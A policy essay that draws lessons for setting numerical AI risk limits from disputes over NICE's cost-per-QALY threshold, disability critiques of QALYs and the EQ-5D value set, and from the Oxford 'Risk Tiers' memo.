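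Next, the regulator could have every developer rerun its model with the same inputs, which should take days or weeks once the model exists. The reruns would give the regulator a first set of comparable figures and show which developers' results change most.

The regulator could organise expert panels itself. The SaferAI researchers found that few specialists have time for such work. If ten developers each needed five different experts to estimate the number of attackers, they would need fifty in total. One shared panel would need five, or perhaps ten to cover a wider range of views, and no developer could choose friendly members. If the panel were wrong, every developer's estimate would be wrong too, so the regulator should publish each expert's answer and let developers submit a second result using their own figure.

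Outside audits cost more. At the prices that Brundage and colleagues suggest, a developer with three major releases a year would pay about $0.9–1.8 million for an AAL-1 audit of each. This is a small expense for the largest companies but could be a serious one for a new company. A regulator could start with the most capable models and use the short form for minor releases.

The regulator should also settle who pays for audits before they become routine. When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may go easy on it to keep the work. Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting. A levy on developers would let the regulator choose the auditors at about the same total cost.

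## Who decides the values built into a standard?

An independent auditor can check how a developer calculated its expected harm, but can't decide how much harm the public should have to accept. Somebody has to choose that limit, which harms count, and how to weigh them against each other. Health technology assessment (HTA) bodies make similar choices, and three of those choices have caused long disputes.

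### How ministers raised NICE's limit

NICE's old range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY came from judgement rather than data. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) traces the range to judgements made in NICE's early years, when nobody had good estimates of what else the health service could achieve with the money. NICE then kept the range for more than twenty years.

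The government announced the rise to £25,000–35,000 on 1 December 2025, as part of a deal with the United States. Britain agreed to spend more on new medicines and take smaller rebates from drug companies. In return, its drug exports would enter the United States without tariffs for at least three years. According to Vallejo-Torres and colleagues, the change came after the United States threatened trade measures and large drug companies warned that they might invest elsewhere. The published text, USTR's *Arrangement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026), starts from the principle that all countries must pay their "fair share" for new drugs.

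Ministers had no legal power to set NICE's range, so they proposed giving themselves that power. They also proposed that NICE need not consult on changes that follow from a minister's order. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports that 76% of the 203 people and organisations who responded opposed the second proposal. The government went ahead with both, and the regulations came into force on 24 March 2026.

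The UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) describes concerns raised by two parliamentary committees. One thought the government had explained too little about its policy, and the other found that the government had made "unusual or unexpected use" of its powers. Members of both Houses tabled motions against the regulations, but the motions lapsed when the session ended.

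Critics mainly object that the health service has a limited budget, so money for new drugs comes out of other care. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite estimates that the service gains a QALY for about £13,000 at the margin. The health department uses £15,000 in its own assessments. Suppose a new drug adds 1,000 QALYs for £35 million, the most NICE would normally accept. At £15,000 per QALY, the same money would have bought:

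£35 million ÷ £15,000 ≈ 2,330 QALYs

Although the drug had passed, patients as a whole would lose about 1,330 QALYs. At the old upper limit of £30,000, they would have lost 1,000.

In July 2026, Cross, Claxton and Hill applied this reasoning to the whole deal in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*. They estimated that, unless the government provided extra money, the deal would cost the health service in England £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and lead to about 229,000 excess deaths.

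A reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objects that this figure leaves out the health patients gain from the new medicines and the fall in drug prices once patents expire. It also questions the assumption that the health service would cut care of average value. If managers cut services that cost £40,000 per QALY, the drug in the example would displace only 875 QALYs, and patients overall would gain more health than they lost. The reply applies the same method to recent pay rises for hospital doctors and estimates 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, which it offers as a reason to distrust the method.

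That comparison shows how uncertain such totals are, but pay rises may well displace care too. NICE (2025) expects the new range to add three to five recommendations a year to the 70 or so it already makes. If that is right, much of the extra money will go on higher prices for drugs that patients would have received anyway. But NICE's estimate may miss drugs that companies would otherwise have launched late in Britain or not at all. Marshall (2026) reports more optimistic industry figures from November 2026 in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*.

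Regardless of these numbers, defenders of the change also argue that elected politicians should decide how much of the health budget goes to new medicines. The government considers this a matter of public policy, and NICE's chief executive agreed that the decision belongs to politicians. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the health economics research group OHE, supports ministers' involvement on similar grounds, because the limit should reflect what society wants, including investment and economic growth. But OHE also wants a regular process in which ministers take independent advice, review the evidence and state what they expect a change to achieve.

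Ministers had no such process in 2025. The health department carried out an impact assessment but hadn't published it by July 2026, and even the reply to Cross and colleagues called for its release. In September the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to examine whether the deal was good value (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*).

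### Do QALYs undervalue disabled people?

Suppose two drugs each cost £200,000 per patient and add ten years of life. The first treats people who will live those years at a quality of 0.9, and the second treats people with a disabling disease who will live them at 0.5. Without discounting, the results are:

£200,000 ÷ (10 × 0.9) ≈ £22,200 per QALY

£200,000 ÷ (10 × 0.5) = £40,000 per QALY

The first drug passes and the second is above NICE's range, though both give patients the same extra time. Disability groups call this discrimination. The American disability rights organisation DREDF adds in *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that some health states score below zero, which implies that they are worse than death. People who live in those states often disagree. The scores usually come from the general public, most of whom have never experienced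 the disability.

The US Congress accepted much of this criticism in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The relevant section, quoted by the patient group AAFA (2023), bars a federally established research institute from using a dollars-per-QALY threshold to decide what care is cost-effective or recommended. It also bars the health secretary from using one to decide what Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, will cover or pay for. The law doesn't stop a private body such as the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review from calculating QALYs.

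In 2023 the US health department (HHS) proposed a wider rule that would bar programmes receiving its money from using methods that value extending a disabled person's life less than extending another person's. NAMD (2023), which represents the directors of state Medicaid programmes for people on low incomes, noted that the rule would affect how their agencies assess value. HHS published the final version, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), in May 2024.

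Defenders of cost-effectiveness analysis reply that it can work without this feature of the QALY. Families USA (2024), a consumer group, supported a ban on discriminatory uses but warned that without some form of cost-effectiveness analysis there is no consistent way to suggest fair drug prices. It prefers the "equal value of life years gained", which counts an added year of life the same for every patient. If each added year counts as 0.85, both drugs in the example cost about £23,500 per unit of benefit.

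The drawback is that if two drugs each add ten years of life, those years would get the same score even if one drug left patients in constant pain. PIPC, an American patients' group that criticises the QALY, accepts that the alternatives also have flaws. NICE has kept the QALY and gives extra weight to severe conditions. If the second drug qualified for the 1.2 weight, its cost per QALY would fall from £40,000 to about £33,300, which is inside the range but still well above the first drug's.

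Economists can calculate how each measure affects each group of patients, but not whether a year of life should count equally for everyone.

### Nine years to replace a set of scores

For years, NICE's reference case also had to rely on quality-of-life scores that few people defended. The five-level EQ-5D questionnaire came out in 2009, and researchers then published a value set for England in a peer-reviewed journal. NICE asked another group of academics to check the work. They had concerns about both the data and the statistical model, and NICE refused to use the new scores.

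Companies could still use the new questionnaire, but they had to convert the answers to the old value set, which was based on interviews from the early 1990s. OHE called the result "a mess" and pointed out that journal reviewers had already approved the English study. The complaint is fair because refusing the new scores meant keeping old ones that had their own problems. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) acknowledges that the old scores were unlikely to reflect what people now value and that survey methods had improved since.

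NICE's defence is that an error in the value set would affect almost every appraisal. It asked for a new study with stricter checks from the start. A separate quality control team reviewed the plan, examined the data at fixed points during collection and tested whether it could reproduce the results. The new British scores passed these checks and went through peer review. NICE issued a position statement on the English scores in August 2017 and adopted their replacement in August 2026.

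Even well-checked scores benefit some patients and disadvantage others. NICE acknowledges that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, because treatments that improve life without extending it tend to look less cost-effective under the new set. It plans to promote the flexibility its methods already allow. Lamb reports that the drug industry's review of 71 appraisals found a similar pattern, and that the industry wants further measures if patients lose access to medicines.

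An AI regulator could face the same delay if it wrote one estimate of annual cybercrime damage into its standard and researchers later doubted it. The regulator would do better to have independent reviewers check the estimate while others were still collecting the data, and to decide in advance what developers should use if it failed the review.

### Value judgements in an AI risk estimate

The first value judgement for AI is how to measure harm. Suppose system A adds 10 expected deaths and $50 million of expected damage a year, while system B adds 2 deaths and $200 million. To rank them on one scale, a regulator has to put a price on a death:

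| Value of preventing one death | System A | System B | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $150 million | $220 million | B |
| $30 million | $350 million | $260 million | A |

The ranking changes at $18.75 million. A regulator could avoid this by keeping deaths and dollars separate, but would then have to set a limit for each. Neither approach captures harms such as damage to fundamental rights, which are hard to express in either unit.

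A regulator must also decide how much weight to give rare disasters. A 10% yearly chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths both come to 10 expected deaths a year. Many people would still worry more about the second. One way to reflect this is to raise the number of deaths to a power above one before multiplying by the probability. With a power of 1.2:

0.1 × 100^1.2 ≈ 25

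0.00001 × 1,000,000^1.2 ≈ 158

The rarer disaster now counts as about six times as bad, whereas with a power of 1 the two would count equally. An expert on hacking or viruses can estimate the probabilities but has no special authority to choose the power.

NICE compares a drug's cost with the health it brings, whereas most AI risk estimates count only harm. Suppose a system adds €60 million a year in expected damage, over a limit of €50 million, but saves businesses €500 million. If the regulator subtracted the savings from the damage, almost any popular product would pass. The people who lose their electricity in an attack may also not be the ones who saved money. A regulator that allowed benefits to offset risks would therefore need rules on which benefits count, much as NICE excludes wages.

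### What the Oxford meeting proposed

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss these choices. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and fixing the response to each tier in advance. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Under this proposal, a developer shouldn't release a system if safeguards can't bring it down to an acceptable tier.

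Caputo and colleagues want numerical tiers wherever the evidence allows. Where it doesn't, developers would use a set of representative scenarios, with the top tier for a fully realized scenario and lower tiers for partial versions. Developers would use capabilities only if scenarios didn't work either. They would classify a system before, during and after training, and again after release if attackers or the system's abilities changed.

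They also propose a safety buffer that grows with the measurement's uncertainty and the tier's severity. If the limit were €50 million and the estimate could be off by €15 million, the regulator might treat any system above €35 million as over the limit. Choosing the size of the buffer also means choosing whether the developer or the public should bear the burden of uncertainty.

The memo leaves open two ways to regulate safeguards. A regulator could let developers choose any combination that reduced risk enough, which would reward them for finding cheaper combinations. Or it could require certain safeguards whatever the cost, such as security against theft of the model. The memo also supports counting benefits in principle, but recommends focusing on harm until researchers can measure benefits better.

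Since June 2025, researchers have made more progress on the numbers than governments have. Caputo and colleagues thought cybersecurity was the best place to start. SaferAI has started there with risk models led by Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the memo, and so have Anterola and colleagues with their common minimum threshold. But no law in force sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, and even the state laws that define a catastrophe set no maximum probability for one.

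### Capability thresholds contain a hidden risk limit

Most developers use capability thresholds, such as whether a model can carry out a whole cyber-attack. Caputo and colleagues accept that these are simpler to test and avoid the uncertainty of estimating harm. But a test may miss dangerous abilities if a model is strong in some areas and weak in others, and its result is a lower bound on what the model can do. The test also doesn't measure how many people would misuse the model or whether the model's safeguards would hold.

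A capability threshold implies some tolerated level of harm, even if nobody has stated it. In the power company example, a developer whose threshold let a system raise the twenty groups' chance of success from 1% to 3% would be accepting up to €40 million of extra damage a year. If the number of groups doubled to forty, the same threshold would expose the public to up to €80 million. A fixed limit of €40 million would instead lower the highest permitted chance of success from 3% to 2%.

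The numerical limit has the opposite weakness, because nobody can observe the number of groups directly. A developer close to the limit could argue that there are eighteen groups instead of twenty, whereas a test result would be harder to dispute. A regulator could combine the two by choosing how much harm to tolerate, then using published assumptions to work out the corresponding test result. Developers would have a clear test to pass, and the regulator would have to revise the test when the assumptions changed.

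### Who could set the limit

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main risk | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Answers to voters, and usually debates in public | Slow, and may ban a method without agreeing on another | Congress and the QALY |
| Regulator | Knows the evidence and can revise the limit | May grow too close to the industry, or keep an old number out of habit | NICE's old range |
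| Expert panel | Can explain what each limit would mean in practice | Has no mandate to decide how much risk others should bear | No close example among the three disputes |
| Developers | Know their systems best | Gain from a loose limit, especially when competitors are ahead | Current AI safety policies |

Caputo and colleagues think public deliberation and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable. They consider developers well placed to do the technical work, but warn that competition tempts developers to cut corners. They also mention that surveys could show what risk the people affected would accept. The EQ-5D study is a useful precedent, since members of the public compared states of health and specialists handled the statistics. In a similar survey about AI, people could choose between frequent small harms and a rare disaster, though answers about a one-in-100,000 risk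 might depend heavily on the wording.

In Britain, ministers now control NICE's limit and NICE controls its other methods. This division makes sense in principle, but the choice of methods can determine whether a system meets the limit. In an earlier example, an AI system passed or failed a $50 million limit depending only on the comparator. If a legislature set the limit and left the comparator to the regulator, the regulator could reverse the result by changing the comparator. A legislature that sets the limit should therefore also set the comparator.

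### Does a written standard expose political pressure or attract it?

The British case supports both views. Because NICE had published its range, everyone could see the size of the change. Economists could estimate how much other patients would lose, critics could dispute their figures, and parliamentary committees could question how ministers had made the decision. If ministers had privately encouraged NICE's committees to be more generous, outsiders would have had trouble proving it.

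NICE's published plans also help people check accusations. Cross and colleagues describe the new quality-of-life scores as part of the American deal, and the government announced its support for the scores on the same day as the deal. But NICE had added the change to its work programme in February 2025, ten months earlier. The scores also make some drugs look less cost-effective, which doesn't obviously benefit the industry.

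However, being able to see the pressure didn't stop it. American negotiators could ask for a change to one number, the threshold, which would affect every standard drug appraisal at once. USTR's *U.S. Government Announces Agreement in Principle with the United Kingdom* records the hope that other trading partners will follow suit. In the government's consultation, 62% of those responding for a business opposed limiting ministers' new power to the threshold, and several respondents wanted ministers to be able to change other methods, including the discount rate. The government refused. Merron (2026), speaking for the government in *Prescription Drugs*, said there should be "a high bar" for changing the threshold again.

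An unwritten standard might not have been safer. The Americans could have bargained directly over prices, and the deal also cut the rebate that companies pay on newer medicines, from 23% in 2025 to 14.5%. Long before 2025, governments had also let NICE accept higher costs through exceptions, such as the range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY that it applies to drugs for very rare diseases. Some of these exceptions followed careful review and public discussion, but they raised what the health service would pay without changing the main range.

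An AI developer can already loosen its own rules without asking anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their cyber rules, and researchers had to go through the companies' documents to compare the changes. With a public limit of €50 million a year, a company or a foreign government that wanted €80 million would have to persuade officials to change a number that everyone could see. The law could make raising the limit harder by requiring the government to publish the expected extra harm, and give the legislature time to vote, before any increase took effect.
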